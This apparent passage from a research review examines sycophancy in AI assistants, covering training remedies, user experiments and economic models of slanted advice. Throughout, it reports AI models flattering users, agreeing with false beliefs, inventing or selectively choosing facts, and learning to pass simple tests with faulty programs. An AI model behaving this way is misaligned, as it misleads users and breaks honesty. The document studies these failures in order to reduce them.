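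### Rewards from checkable answers

A program can check the answers to some questions immediately. If a reward based on such a check favours a wrong answer that agrees with the user, Shapira and colleagues regard this as a fault in how the developer specified the check. The same bias in human ratings would reflect what the raters prefer.

Training with a reliable check corrects only the behaviour that the check tests. Two of the open models that Yang and colleagues studied, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, were trained on checkable answers after their training on preferences. Both then gave up correct answers to maths and medical questions under pressure more often than before. The rate rose from 63.8 to 67.9 percent in OLMo 3 and from 45.1 to 45.7 percent in Tülu 3. Across the three sycophancy tests, the only score that fell in either model was OLMo 3's on personal advice, by 1.1 points.

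A likely reason is that a typical maths problem contains no user with an opinion. A developer could add one by writing a wrong answer into the prompt as the user's guess and leaving the check unchanged, so that the model would lose its reward by agreeing. This would still cover only questions whose answers a program can check, which excludes whether the owner should open her branch or whether she had treated her business partner fairly.

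### Hiding the user's opinion

In Prendergast's model, an employee who has no hint of his boss's opinion reports what he found. Developers can create a similar condition by hiding the user's opinion from the rater or the assistant.

Blind grading hides the user's stated belief from the rater. The rater might see the owner's question about the branch but not the owner's statement that she is sure it will succeed, and so could not reward an answer for supporting that belief. Raters could still favour answers that match their own beliefs, although the untested conjecture by Shapira and colleagues implies that they will do so less when someone else wrote the prompt. But a rater who cannot see a user's false belief also cannot tell whether the answer should have corrected it.

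Hiding information from the assistant may not help if training still rewards it for satisfying users. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) examines models trained on the satisfaction of users, some of whom want validation even when they are at fault. A model that can identify these users learns to validate them in particular, while one that can't may become more willing to endorse everyone.

A simpler method is to remove the opinion from the user's message before the assistant answers. In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) wrote 40 debatable questions, such as whether couples with the same mother tongue have stronger bonds, and turned each into ten statements of varying certainty. Three models answered, and two graded the answers for sycophancy. Answers to questions scored close to zero, 24 percentage points lower than answers to statements. Scores were lowest for bare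 statements, higher for "I believe" and highest for "I am convinced".

The researchers then tried several remedies on the statements. In one, a model rewrote the statement as a question and passed only the question to a second model. In another, the same model rewrote the statement and answered it. The table shows the factor by which each remedy reduced the odds of an answer scoring above any given level. These factors are calculated from the study's coefficients.

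| Remedy | Reduction in odds |
|---|---|
| Rewrite as a question, second model answers | 5.4 times |
| Rewrite as a question, same model answers | 2.6 times |
| Tell the model to answer "without being sycophantic" | 1.9 times |
| Change "I believe" to "the user believes" | 1.3 times |

The difference between the first two rows suggests that hiding the original statement from the assistant helps. But part of the improvement may come from the measure itself. Graders looked for excessive agreement and alignment with the user's preferences, and a neutral question contains no opinion to agree with. The questions also had no correct answers, so the experiment could not show whether the advice became more accurate. Dubois and colleagues warn that rewriting may subtly change what a user meant, and that some users need reassurance.

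Hiding an opinion also discards the evidence in it. In the worked example about customer numbers, an employee without the hint was still nearly as accurate as one who used it honestly, and far more accurate than one who used it to please his boss. Hiding the opinion discards more evidence when the user knows more than the assistant, as a patient does about her own symptoms.

Rewriting can also deal with deference that began before approval training. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models from different stages of training. Even the base models, trained only to predict text, moved their answers towards a claim in the prompt, and moved them further when the claim came from a professor than from an unreliable person. Base models largely kept their answers when a user objected without giving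 a reason, but every later version changed its answers more often. When the user named an alternative, most later versions changed firmly held answers about as often as loosely held ones. Rewriting can remove a belief that comes with the question, but it is harder to apply to an objection, because the user is sometimes right and the assistant needs that information.

### Taking off points for agreement

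Shapira and colleagues propose leaving the ratings as they are and subtracting a penalty, λ, from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. The size of the penalty follows from their formula for the trained model. Let p be the starting model's probability of agreeing. Let m₁ be the average of e^(βr) over its agreeing answers, and m₀ the average over its corrections. Training changes the odds of agreement to

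odds after training = p / (1 − p) × m₁ / m₀

Subtracting λ from the reward of every agreeing answer multiplies m₁ by e^(−βλ). The odds then stay where they started if e^(−βλ) × m₁ / m₀ = 1, which gives

λ = (1/β) × ln(m₁ / m₀)

If m₁ is smaller than m₀, training already reduces agreement and the penalty is zero. Theorem 6 proves that, of all the models that agree no more often than the starting model, the penalty produces the one closest in KL divergence to what ordinary training would have produced. The penalty changes how likely the model is to agree or correct, but leaves the relative probabilities of answers within each group unchanged.

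When every agreeing answer scores exactly one point more than every correction, the penalty is one point. In the earlier example, where a few excellent corrections scored 3, the penalty would be 0.33 points at β = 1 and zero at β = 2. A developer who trains harder therefore has to recalculate it. In principle, each prompt needs its own penalty. Shapira and colleagues suggest using one penalty for all prompts that express a false belief, which prevents an increase on average but not on every prompt.

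The penalty requires developers to know which beliefs are false. Suppose that 80 percent of users are right, and that the starting model agrees with 90 percent of those who are right and 30 percent of those who are wrong. A reward model that cannot tell the two groups apart gives agreement a lead of one point. With β = 1, training has these results:

| Penalty | Agrees when the user is right | Agrees when the user is wrong | Correct overall |
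|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 54% | 86% |
| 1 point, false beliefs only | 96% | 30% | 91% |
| 1 point, every prompt | 90% | 30% | 86% |
| 2 points, every prompt | 77% | 14% | 79% |

A one-point penalty on every prompt brings no overall gain, because the model contradicts more of the users who are right, who are the majority. Doubling the penalty makes the model worse than having none. Raters would have reason to object, since Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that people often preferred agreement when the user's claim was valid. Developers might not notice the damage. According to *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), common sycophancy tests measure how far a model gives in to users and treat zero as the best score, so they cannot detect a model that has started to disagree too much.

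Developers also need a program that detects agreement, and training may teach the model to agree in ways the program misses, such as by choosing facts that support the user's view. Shapira and colleagues did not test their penalty, but they cite an earlier experiment in which Papadatos and Freedman reduced sycophancy by subtracting an agreement score from the reward and then selecting the highest-scoring of several answers. Even a perfect penalty only stops training from increasing the agreement a model already shows, which was considerable in the models Yang and colleagues studied.

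### Judging the choice or the result

Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, asks when a client is better off not seeing what her advisor does. Suppose the owner lets a consultant choose between a site by the harbour and one by the station, each equally likely to be better. Half of all consultants are able. An able consultant always recognises when the harbour is better, but has to guess when the station is better. The others always guess. The consultant does not know whether he is able. The probability that he is able is 3/5 if his information points to the harbour and 1/3 if it points to the station.

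Suppose the owner sees both his choice and its outcome, and expects him to follow his own information. The table shows how likely she would then think it is that he is able.

| His choice | The harbour was better | The station was better |
|---|---|---|
| Harbour | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Station | 0 | 1/2 |

Choosing the harbour never makes him look worse and sometimes makes him look better, so he chooses it regardless of his information. He is right half the time, and she learns nothing about him. If she sees only whether the choice succeeded, she puts the probability that he is able at 3/5 after a success and 1/3 after a failure. He then wants to succeed, so he follows his information and is right 5/8 of the time.

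The owner had no opinion about the sites, so the consultant was conforming to her idea of what able consultants choose. The problem disappears if able consultants choose the station at least three-quarters of the time when it is the better site. Prat also shows that the more likely the client is to see the result, the more safely she can observe the consultant's choice, because only the fear of failure deters the consultant from conforming.

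The owner has to read advice to use it, so the answer can't be hidden from her. But raters could judge work such as a program by its result, without reading the assistant's account of how it was done. If they see only the account, Prat's argument suggests that training will favour accounts that look the way competent work usually looks. The models trained by Wen and colleagues became better at defending wrong answers, but they also learned to pass simple tests with faulty programs, so judging by results requires thorough tests.

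A rater who ignores the assistant's conduct may also miss careless or harmful steps on the way to a good result. *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation* points out that models like Prat's leave out effort, while in Holmström's the agent works harder when his client sees more.

Delaying disclosure may be more useful to developers than secrecy. Prat concludes that clients should not see an advisor's choice until they can see its consequences, and notes that open-government laws in more than 30 countries allowed some secrecy while officials were still deciding. Developers could show raters an answer and its outcome together, as Liang and colleagues did with their simulated customers.

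### Which change suits which question

For facts that a program can check quickly, the best choice is probably to reward correct answers and include users' wrong guesses in the training prompts. Penalizing agreement adds little here, because a developer who can identify users' false beliefs can usually reward the right answer directly.

When the outcome of advice will be known soon, as with a purchase, developers should wait for it before collecting ratings. Simulating the outcome is a reasonable substitute when it follows from facts the developer already has. Neither method helps much with a restaurant branch that may take years to succeed or fail. In that case, the owner can at least phrase her request as a question and give the assistant her sales figures without her conclusion.

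When people disagree about the right answer, as in many quarrels, there may be no truth to reveal and no false belief to penalise, but hiding which side the user is on still works. One test in the ELEPHANT benchmark, which Yang and colleagues describe, uses 1,591 pairs of accounts of the same conflict, one from each side. A model that absolves both narrators has probably sided with whoever was asking, unless nobody was to blame. Developers could train a model on such pairs and reward it for reaching the same verdict on who was at fault. The model might consistently blame the wrong person, but it would no longer be rewarded for siding with whoever is asking.

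## Whether users prefer agreement and whether it misleads them

A developer who trains an assistant to correct people more often may lose users who enjoy agreement. How serious this conflict is depends on whether users reward agreeable assistants and how much harm agreement does. Agreement may do little harm if users, like the rational clients in the economic models, expect slant and discount it.

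### Agreement against disapproval

Much of the evidence that users reward agreement comes from *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (*Science*, March 2026), which studied 2,405 people in the United States. In two of the experiments, participants imagined being in a quarrel in which Reddit users had judged them to be wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In another, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that was either endorsing or critical.

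Cheng and colleagues found that participants rated the endorsing replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality. Where the researchers compared two AI systems, participants also trusted the endorsing one 6 to 9 percent more and rated their likelihood of using it again 13 percent higher. But the other AI disapproved of them, so they may have disliked criticism more than they liked agreement. The researchers did not include a neutral AI because people often took neutral replies as approval.

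*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) reports that Rathje and colleagues found a similar preference. Brief conversations with a sycophantic AI made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and led them to rate themselves as more intelligent and empathetic. They still thought its answers were better and were more willing to use it again. The conversations covered four divisive political issues, and only models instructed to agree or disagree sometimes affected attitudes; ordinary models had no effect.

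Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, had 500 people briefly discuss a personal problem with three unlabelled chatbots, one agreeable, one neutral and one challenging, and then choose which to continue with. Participants chose the agreeable one 54.6 percent of the time, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice. This suggests that they chose it more because they liked being agreed with than because they took agreement as a sign of quality.

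However, the neutral chatbot was colder than an ordinary assistant because a second model had removed validating language from its answers, so some participants may have been choosing warmth rather than agreement. The appeal also lasted beyond a first conversation. In a separate three-week experiment, people with an agreeable chatbot felt increasingly understood by it, even though it kept no memory between sessions.

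### More agreement than usual

The economists John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann asked whether people want more agreement than they already get. For *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, they recruited 1,510 Americans in March 2026 and gave each ten decisions from a set of 30. The set included how to split $1,000 between a savings account and a stock fund, how much of $3 to send to a stranger, and how far to revise a probability after seeing new evidence.

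Participants read about a decision and said which way they were leaning. For some decisions they then chose without advice. For others they first talked for about three minutes to an ordinary chatbot, or to one with an extra instruction to help them feel confident in their leaning. Both ran on either GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, and participants did not know which version they had. The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, since 62 percent of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning. The extra instruction increased this to 77 percent.

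Participants liked the more sycophantic version slightly less. On five-point scales, they rated it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, though this last difference is only weakly significant. These effects are tiny, but they are evidence against a strong demand for extra agreement. The choice of model mattered more, as participants were about 5 percentage points more likely to want the same chatbot again if it ran on GPT-5.2 than on GPT-4o.

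These results do not contradict the others, because users may like partial agreement best, as readers do in Mullainathan and Shleifer's model. They could then prefer today's assistants to a neutral one without wanting more agreement. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be close to the level of agreement users like best. To test this, researchers would have to offer people chatbots ranging from critical to servile for the same decisions.

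Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the 60 standard opening messages from their experiment, one for each leaning on each decision, to 54 other models from eight companies. All 54 gave more considerations supporting the user's leaning than opposing it. About 65 percent were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment, and none was as sycophantic as the version with the extra instruction. Sycophancy had risen only slightly among models released since 2024, and the trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.136). If it continued, models would take about ten years to become as sycophantic as the version with the extra instruction.

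This is reasonable evidence that companies were not steadily making their models more agreeable up to the spring of 2026. It covers only first replies to short messages about economic decisions, so sycophancy could still have risen in long conversations or in replies about personal matters.

### How a rational user discounts agreement

Even if users like agreement, it need not mislead them. Suppose a user thinks it equally likely that vaccines are safe or dangerous, and tells a chatbot that she is worried. As in the model by Chandra and colleagues, any one fact about vaccines points towards the truth with probability 3/5. Half the time the chatbot reports a fact at random. The other half, it says something alarming to agree with her, inventing it if necessary. The probabilities of an alarming answer are then

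P(alarming | dangerous) = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8

P(alarming | safe) = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7

The table shows how likely she should think it is that vaccines are dangerous after one answer.

| Answer | If she thinks the chatbot is impartial | If she knows how it behaves |
|---|---|---|
| Alarming | 60% | 53% |
| Reassuring | 40% | 40% |

A user who knows how the chatbot behaves gives little weight to agreement but fully trusts disagreement, because the chatbot contradicts her only when it reports a real fact. The slant doesn't mislead her on average, but she can't tell real alarming facts from invented ones, and three quarters of the answers are alarming. She would need about three times as many answers to learn as much as she would from an impartial chatbot.

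If the chatbot only selects facts, she can recover more information, provided she knows exactly how it chooses. Suppose it always looks at two true facts and reports the more alarming one. An alarming answer should then raise her estimate to 57 percent, and a reassuring one should lower it to 31 percent, because both facts must have been reassuring. She learns slightly more than she would from one fact picked at random, but less than she would from seeing both.

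### False certainty in a rational user

Real users don't know how often their assistant is just agreeing with them. Chandra and colleagues simulated two kinds of user who reason perfectly from their assumptions. A "naïve" user believes the chatbot is impartial. An "informed" user knows the chatbot may be sycophantic and estimates how often from its answers. For each rate of sycophancy, the researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds and counted how many users ever became 99 percent sure of the false answer.

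Naïve users can easily talk themselves into a false belief. A user who happens to voice a worry hears something alarming, becomes more worried and is then more likely to voice a worry again. A chatbot that invented evidence when necessary produced significantly more false certainty than an impartial one, even at a 10 percent rate of sycophancy. At 100 percent, half of the users became sure of the false answer.

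Informed users did much better, but their risk was still higher than with an impartial chatbot when the rate was between 10 and 50 percent. Above 50 percent, the risk fell because users noticed the pattern and stopped trusting the chatbot. They then learned little and stayed close to their original 50 percent. Chandra and colleagues estimate very roughly, from tests of several leading models, that the real rate is 50 to 70 percent.

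A chatbot that only selected which true facts to present was safer for naïve users than one that made facts up, but more dangerous for informed users, probably because selection is harder to detect than fabrication.

If an informed user starts out 50 percent sure of a claim and her assumptions about the chatbot are correct, she can become 99 percent sure of a falsehood in at most about 1 percent of conversations, averaged over the rates of sycophancy she considered possible. Otherwise she would be wrong too often to justify 99 percent confidence. The risks in the simulations are much larger for naïve users because they falsely believe the chatbot is impartial. Chandra and colleagues argue that even a small increase in risk matters when a chatbot has a billion users.

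### Examples that fit the user's guess

Batista and Griffiths proved a related result about a user who is trying to discover a rule and does not know that the AI is slanted. She gives each possible rule h a probability p(h), and tells the AI one rule, h\*, which she picks with those probabilities. The AI replies with an example d that fits h\*, whether or not h\* is correct. Overall, an example d therefore arrives with probability

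m(d) = sum over h\* of p(d | h\*) × p(h\*)

By Bayes' rule, she then gives rule h the probability p(d | h) × p(h) / m(d). Averaged over all the examples she might receive, this is

sum over d of m(d) × p(d | h) × p(h) / m(d) = p(h)

The m(d) terms cancel, and the probabilities p(d | h) add up to 1, so on average the conversation leaves her beliefs where they began and brings her no closer to the truth. But each user becomes more certain, because every example seems to support the rule she favours. If all users start by giving the correct rule a 30 percent chance, about 30 percent of them will eventually be sure of it and the rest will be sure of a wrong one. If the examples were chosen independently of their guesses, nearly all of them would eventually find the correct rule.

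Batista and Griffiths tested this with a version of a classic puzzle. They told 557 people that the sequence 2-4-6 followed a rule, without revealing that the rule was "all three numbers are even". In each of three rounds, participants guessed the rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Between rounds, GPT-5.1 gave them a new sequence. Many people first guess a rule that is too narrow, such as "numbers that increase by two", and a sequence like 8-10-12 fits both that guess and the true rule. The table shows how participants did with different kinds of sequence.

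| Sequences from the AI | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to contradict the guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to confirm the guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| No instructions on what to choose | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People who saw random even numbers found the rule five times as often as those who used GPT-5.1 without special instructions. Sequences that confirmed a guess made people more confident in it, even when it was wrong, which also fits the theory well.

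The evidence on discovery is weaker than the fivefold gap suggests. That comparison was exploratory, and the main planned comparison, between confirming and contradicting sequences, was not significant (p = 0.143). In another group, GPT-5.1 was instructed to validate participants enthusiastically but was not told which sequences to show. In that group, 11.8 percent found the rule, twice as many as with the ordinary version. The harm therefore seems to come more from the choice of examples than from flattery. The experiment also had no group without an AI, so it can't show whether using GPT-5.1 was worse than working alone.

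### Advice that drew choices together

Conlon and Schwardmann did have a group without AI, and their main result points the other way. For each decision, they compared people who had leaned towards a higher answer, such as giving more money, with people who had leaned towards a lower one. Without advice, the two groups' final choices were 1.03 standard deviations apart. They measured the effect of a chatbot by

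change in the gap = effect on those leaning up − effect on those leaning down

The ordinary chatbot lowered the choices of people who leaned toward higher choices by 0.113 standard deviations and raised those of people who leaned toward lower ones by 0.103. The gap between the two groups therefore shrank by 0.216 standard deviations, or about a fifth, even though most of what the chatbot said supported each person's leaning. The estimated gap shrank in 25 of the 30 decisions. Of 249 experts in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, 82 percent had predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would widen the gap.

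Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that the chatbot also gave people information they had overlooked. In a game about contributing to a shared fund, for example, it told one participant that each dollar he put in would return only 40 cents to him. On the seven tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot reduced the average error by 0.12 standard deviations. A point against someone's leaning may also influence them more because they are less likely to have thought of it already.

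The more sycophantic version almost eliminated the effect. The gap shrank by only 0.03 standard deviations, which was statistically indistinguishable from no change. Sycophancy therefore influenced participants, but even this version did not make their choices more extreme than if they had received no advice.

### Whether people discount slant

The effect on choices is roughly what we would expect if users discount slant. A more slanted chatbot gives them less information, so their choices should stay closer to what they would have been without advice. But their confidence doesn't fit. On decisions without a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot raised people's certainty about their choice by 0.13 standard deviations, and the more sycophantic one raised it by 0.20. If users had discounted the extra agreement, they should have been less certain with the more sycophantic chatbot. It also made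 people more confident that their initial leaning was in the right direction.

Cheng and colleagues found further evidence that people fail to discount agreement. Participants rated the endorsing and critical AIs as equally objective, according to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026). This may be because the endorsing AI rarely told users outright that they were right and often expressed approval in neutral, academic language. Dan Jurafsky, the senior author, said users know that models flatter them but don't know that the flattery makes them more self-centred and dogmatic.

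In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply came from an AI and others that the same reply came from a person. Participants trusted the reply less when they thought it came from an AI, but its endorsement influenced their judgement just as much. Thaler's receivers trusted senders even when they knew the senders were paid to please them.

Some people look for signs of slant. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, analysed posts from the second half of 2025 in a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Users described proposing bad ideas to see whether the chatbot would object, pretending to be someone else, and putting the same question to several chatbots. These tests are sensible because a single agreeable answer doesn't show whether the chatbot would have agreed with the opposite view.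 But people who post about sycophancy are more alert to it than most, and some of them wanted reassurance from the chatbot anyway.

Suspicion of sycophancy may also come too late or have little effect. Chandra and colleagues describe Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe, and Allan Brooks, who thought he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery. Both eventually suspected that their chatbots were sycophantic, yet their delusions continued. In Conlon and Schwardmann's much more ordinary setting, the chatbot affected people who named sycophancy as a drawback of AI about as much as it affected everyone else.

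To measure discounting directly, researchers have to vary the slant and ask people how much of it they notice. Sinan Aral, Raphaël Raux and Rui Zuo are doing this at MIT, in a project LaMontagne describes in *AI Sycophancy*. They vary how far an answer moves towards the user's belief separately from how flattering it sounds, which should show whether people detect one more easily than the other.

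### Why the results differ

The experiments disagree partly because they compared sycophantic AI with different alternatives and measured different outcomes.

| Experiment | Task | Alternative | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Judge one's part in a quarrel | A critical AI | Feeling in the right, willingness to make amends |
| Batista and Griffiths | Guess a rule | An AI showing other examples | Finding the rule, confidence |
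| Conlon and Schwardmann | Make economic decisions | No AI | Final choices |

The measured effect of sycophancy depends heavily on the comparison group. If Conlon and Schwardmann had compared only their two chatbots, they would have found that extra sycophancy pushed choices apart by 0.18 standard deviations, and their result would have looked like those of the other experiments. In Cheng and colleagues' live chats, people who talked to the endorsing AI felt 25 percent more in the right than those who talked to the critical one, and were 10 percent less willing to make amends. Without a group that talked to no AI, we can't tell how much of this difference came from the endorsement and how much from the criticism.

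Another experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, with 1,099 people, suggests that the criticism played a part. One conversation with a sycophantic AI did not make people blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, than one with a neutral AI did. This does not refute Cheng and colleagues' result, because blame and willingness to apologise are different measures.

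The tasks also differed in what the AI could add. In the economic decisions, it could explain the rules or do a calculation. In the number puzzle, participants depended on the AI for new examples, so when those examples were biased, they had little other evidence. In a quarrel, the AI has only the user's account and may have no new facts to offset its agreement. If this explanation is right, sycophancy should do the most harm where the assistant has the least independent information.

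Conlon and Schwardmann's data give this idea only limited support. The ordinary chatbot made choices converge more among people who had at first misunderstood the instructions, and so had more to learn, but the difference was not significant. The estimated effect on moral decisions was less than half as large as on the others and could have been zero, but this difference was not significant either. None of the 30 decisions concerned a real quarrel or a belief that participants had held for years.

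Some of the remaining disagreement comes from comparing different outcomes. People can become more confident without changing what they choose, as participants did with the more sycophantic chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's study. That study's results on confidence are therefore closer to Batista and Griffiths's than the headline findings suggest.

Other differences are harder to explain. When instructed to be more sycophantic, GPT-4o still drew people's choices together by about 0.1 standard deviations, but GPT-5.2 did not. Choices also converged more among people who used AI at least weekly than among those who used it less often. Frequent users may have been better at getting useful information from the chatbot, but the experiment did not test this.

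## Competition between providers and personalised assistants

A user who suspects her assistant of flattering her can ask a rival company's assistant instead. Economists disagree about whether this kind of competition reduces slant, because they make different assumptions about what clients want. A newspaper whose readers want accuracy takes a bigger risk by slanting a report when a rival can expose it. But if readers enjoy having their beliefs confirmed, two newspapers may slant more than one would.

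### Rivals who expose slant

In the single-newspaper model of Gentzkow and Shapiro, readers sometimes learn the truth by chance. In a version with several newspapers, they can also learn it from a rival. One newspaper reports a scoop, and the others then find out the truth for certain and publish their own reports. They care only about their reputations, which a false report could damage, so they report honestly. The more rivals there are, the more likely a reader is to see one of their reports.

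Let μ₀ be the chance that the truth emerges without the rivals, and q the chance that a reader sees a rival's report. Then

total chance of feedback = μ₀ + (1 − μ₀) × q

In the section on reputation, the weak restaurant consultants misreported 16 percent of their unfavourable surveys when the chance of feedback was 10 percent, and became honest once it reached about 29.5 percent. If the owner also has a 25 percent chance of seeing a rival's accurate report, the total chance of feedback rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.25, or 32.5 percent, so the consultants stop misreporting.

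The rivals must have separate owners for competition to reduce slant. If one company owned every newspaper and readers knew that all of them were equally good, readers would conclude from any contradiction between them that the company was not high quality. Each newspaper would therefore repeat what the first one printed, true or false, and slant would be the same however many newspapers the company owned.

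Separate owners may also want to damage each other. A newspaper that can make accusations without proof might accuse an honest rival. If it has to pay for proof, however, wanting to damage the rival gives it a reason to look for real errors.

Gentzkow and Shapiro tested the prediction on local television news in 58 American markets before the 2000 presidential election. They measured how unequally stations divided speaking time between George W. Bush and Al Gore. The division was more equal in markets with more local news stations, by about a third of a standard deviation for each additional station. The result held after they controlled for region, population and income. But equal time is a poor measure of accuracy, and they did not test whether stations leaned towards their viewers' beliefs.

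They also describe how the CBS programme *60 Minutes* held back photographs from the Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq for two weeks at the request of the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. CBS showed them when it learned that a *New Yorker* reporter was working on the same story. Competition overcame government pressure in this case, but the case is weaker evidence that competition would overcome a wish to please viewers.

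### Rivals who move apart

In Mullainathan and Shleifer's model, readers like news that confirms their beliefs. When all readers share a belief, adding a second newspaper lowers the price but doesn't change the slant. When readers' beliefs are spread evenly between two extremes, a single newspaper that wants to sell to everyone slants towards the average belief. Two competing newspapers instead slant in opposite directions, each towards a belief 1.5 times as far from the average as the most extreme reader's.

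They do this to avoid a price war. Similar newspapers have to undercut each other, while very different ones can charge more. The table shows one newspaper's options when its rival slants towards 1.5, the most extreme readers are at −1 and 1, and readers dislike slant and disagreement equally. Prices are in units of reader satisfaction.

| Belief it slants towards | Price | Share of readers | Price × share |
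|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.88 | 63% | 1.17 |
| −1 | 2.71 | 54% | 1.47 |
| −1.5 | 3.00 | 50% | 1.50 |
| −2 | 3.21 | 46% | 1.47 |

Suppose restaurant owners expect a street to bring them anywhere from 800 to 1,200 customers a week, and the figure from a survey is 1,100. With these preferences, a consultancy reports a number halfway between the survey figure and the belief it slants towards. A single consultancy selling one report to everyone slants towards 1,000 and reports 1,050. Two competing consultancies slant towards 700 and 1,300, and report 900 and 1,200. A company that owned both would still offer different reports, but Mullainathan and Shleifer note that it would not slant towards beliefs beyond those of its most extreme customers. Common ownership therefore limits slant in this model, whereas in Gentzkow and Shapiro's it removes a check on slant.

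The result holds only if every reader still buys a newspaper and the newspapers set their prices after choosing their slant. If both had to charge the same fixed price, or nothing, each could gain readers only by moving towards the middle. The prediction is therefore less convincing for free assistants than for ones that compete on price. Jann and Schottmüller (2025), in *Manufactured Ignorance*, find that the wish to avoid price competition can make news less informative even when readers have no bias.

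Someone who reads both newspapers can still benefit from their differences. If each omits the facts its own readers dislike, the two together contain all the facts. In Mullainathan and Shleifer's example, the Clinton–Lewinsky affair, left-wing newspapers printed facts that excused the president and right-wing newspapers printed facts that incriminated him. Reading two newspapers that slant the same way is no better than reading only the less slanted one.

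### Specialisation without slant

Competition can also do harm when readers want only accurate information and nobody slants it. Perego and Yuksel (2022), in *Media Competition and Social Disagreement*, study newspapers with limited space. A healthcare bill, for example, might affect the quality of care, which everyone values, as well as the deficit and redistribution, on which people disagree. Covering one of these topics in more detail leaves a newspaper less space for the others.

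In the model, Perego and Yuksel place readers evenly around a circle according to their priorities on the divisive topics. Each of N newspapers serves an equal arc of the circle. Let x be the share of its emphasis that goes to the topic everyone cares about, measured by the squares of the weights it gives to the topics. Their formula for the value of information implies that the best choice is

x = 1 / (1 + c²), where c = (N/π) × sin(π/N)

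A single newspaper devotes all its emphasis to the common topic. With two newspapers the share is 71 percent, with four it is 55 percent, and it approaches 50 percent as more enter.

Readers then know more about what matters to them and pay less for it. But they learn about different things, so they disagree more about whether the bill should pass. Perego and Yuksel show that in a large enough society this leaves everyone worse off, even after accounting for the lower price. The harm arises because readers must decide on the bill collectively. An owner deciding only about her own restaurant would benefit from a source that specialised in her concerns.

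### How well assistants fit these models

A rival assistant can expose slant only if someone compares its answer with the slanted one. Journalists can read other newspapers' reports, but an assistant's answer usually stays in a private conversation. Few users are likely to compare chatbots as deliberately as the Reddit users Noshin and colleagues studied.

Companies can also compare assistants by testing them on the same questions. *From Preference Data to Personalization*, by researchers at Meta, reports error rates for models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and Meta itself. This resembles the rival reports in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, except that the user learns how often an assistant errs, not whether it misled her.

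A second assistant's answer is less useful as a check when both assistants tend to make the same errors. Several apps may run on the same model, and models from different companies may have learned the same misconception from similar text. Suppose two assistants are each wrong on 20 percent of questions. If their errors are independent, the second is right on 80 percent of the questions the first gets wrong. If half of each assistant's errors come from misconceptions they share, the second is right on only 44 percent of those questions.

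The user also has to believe the correction. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. The chatbot was less persuasive when they saw it as politically biased. If assistants became associated with political parties, as newspapers have, a correction from the other side's assistant might fail to persuade the users who most needed it.

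Competition rewards accuracy only if users switch assistants when they discover errors, and it rewards agreement if they switch when an assistant contradicts them. The evidence in the last section is mixed. Users chose an agreeable chatbot over colder alternatives but slightly disliked extra sycophancy, and the comparison of 54 models found no clear rise in sycophancy since 2024. The experiments concerned short conversations, and people may choose a provider for other reasons, such as its price or how well its assistant writes code.

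### A separate answer for every user

Disagreement among readers can keep a newspaper honest, because it prints the same report for all of them. Suppose a consultant publishes a single report on whether restaurants on a street will succeed. One owner is 80 percent sure they will succeed, and another is 80 percent sure they will fail. With the strong and weak consultants from the earlier example, predicting success raises his reputation with the optimist from 0.50 to 0.52 and lowers it with the pessimist to 0.43. Predicting failure does the reverse. His average reputation is 0.48 either way, so he gains nothing by misreporting, and even a small chance of feedback makes honesty the better choice.

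Gentzkow and Shapiro prove that a source with equal numbers of both kinds of reader must report honestly. Two newspapers can also divide the market, each slanting towards its own side. A single consultant can likewise slant his reports towards each owner if he answers them privately. With no feedback, he would then misreport 23 percent of the findings that contradict each owner, whether optimist or pessimist.

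An assistant that knows what each user believes is in the position of the private consultant. In Perego and Yuksel's model, it takes a very large number of competing newspapers to reach what they call a "Daily Me", in which every reader has a source that suits her exactly. One company with a personalised assistant could achieve this alone.

A personalised assistant need not slant its reports more than competing providers do. In the example of the 1,100-customer survey, a personalised assistant in Mullainathan and Shleifer's model would report 1,150 to an owner who expected 1,200, and 950 to one who expected 800. The two competing consultancies would have reported 1,200 and 900. But each owner gets the report she likes best from the personalised assistant, so she has little reason to look for another. If she consults a second assistant personalised to her, it will slant the same way, and she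 loses the benefit of reading two newspapers with opposite slants.

*Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) models an AI whose objective includes both accuracy and how well off the user feels. The AI tilts its advice towards what she would like to believe. A sophisticated user can correct for the tilt, but she still learns less because the answers respond less to the facts. Users who already know more get better and less tilted advice. The tilt does the most damage when what a user wants to be true differs from what she believes.

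### How much assistants adapt

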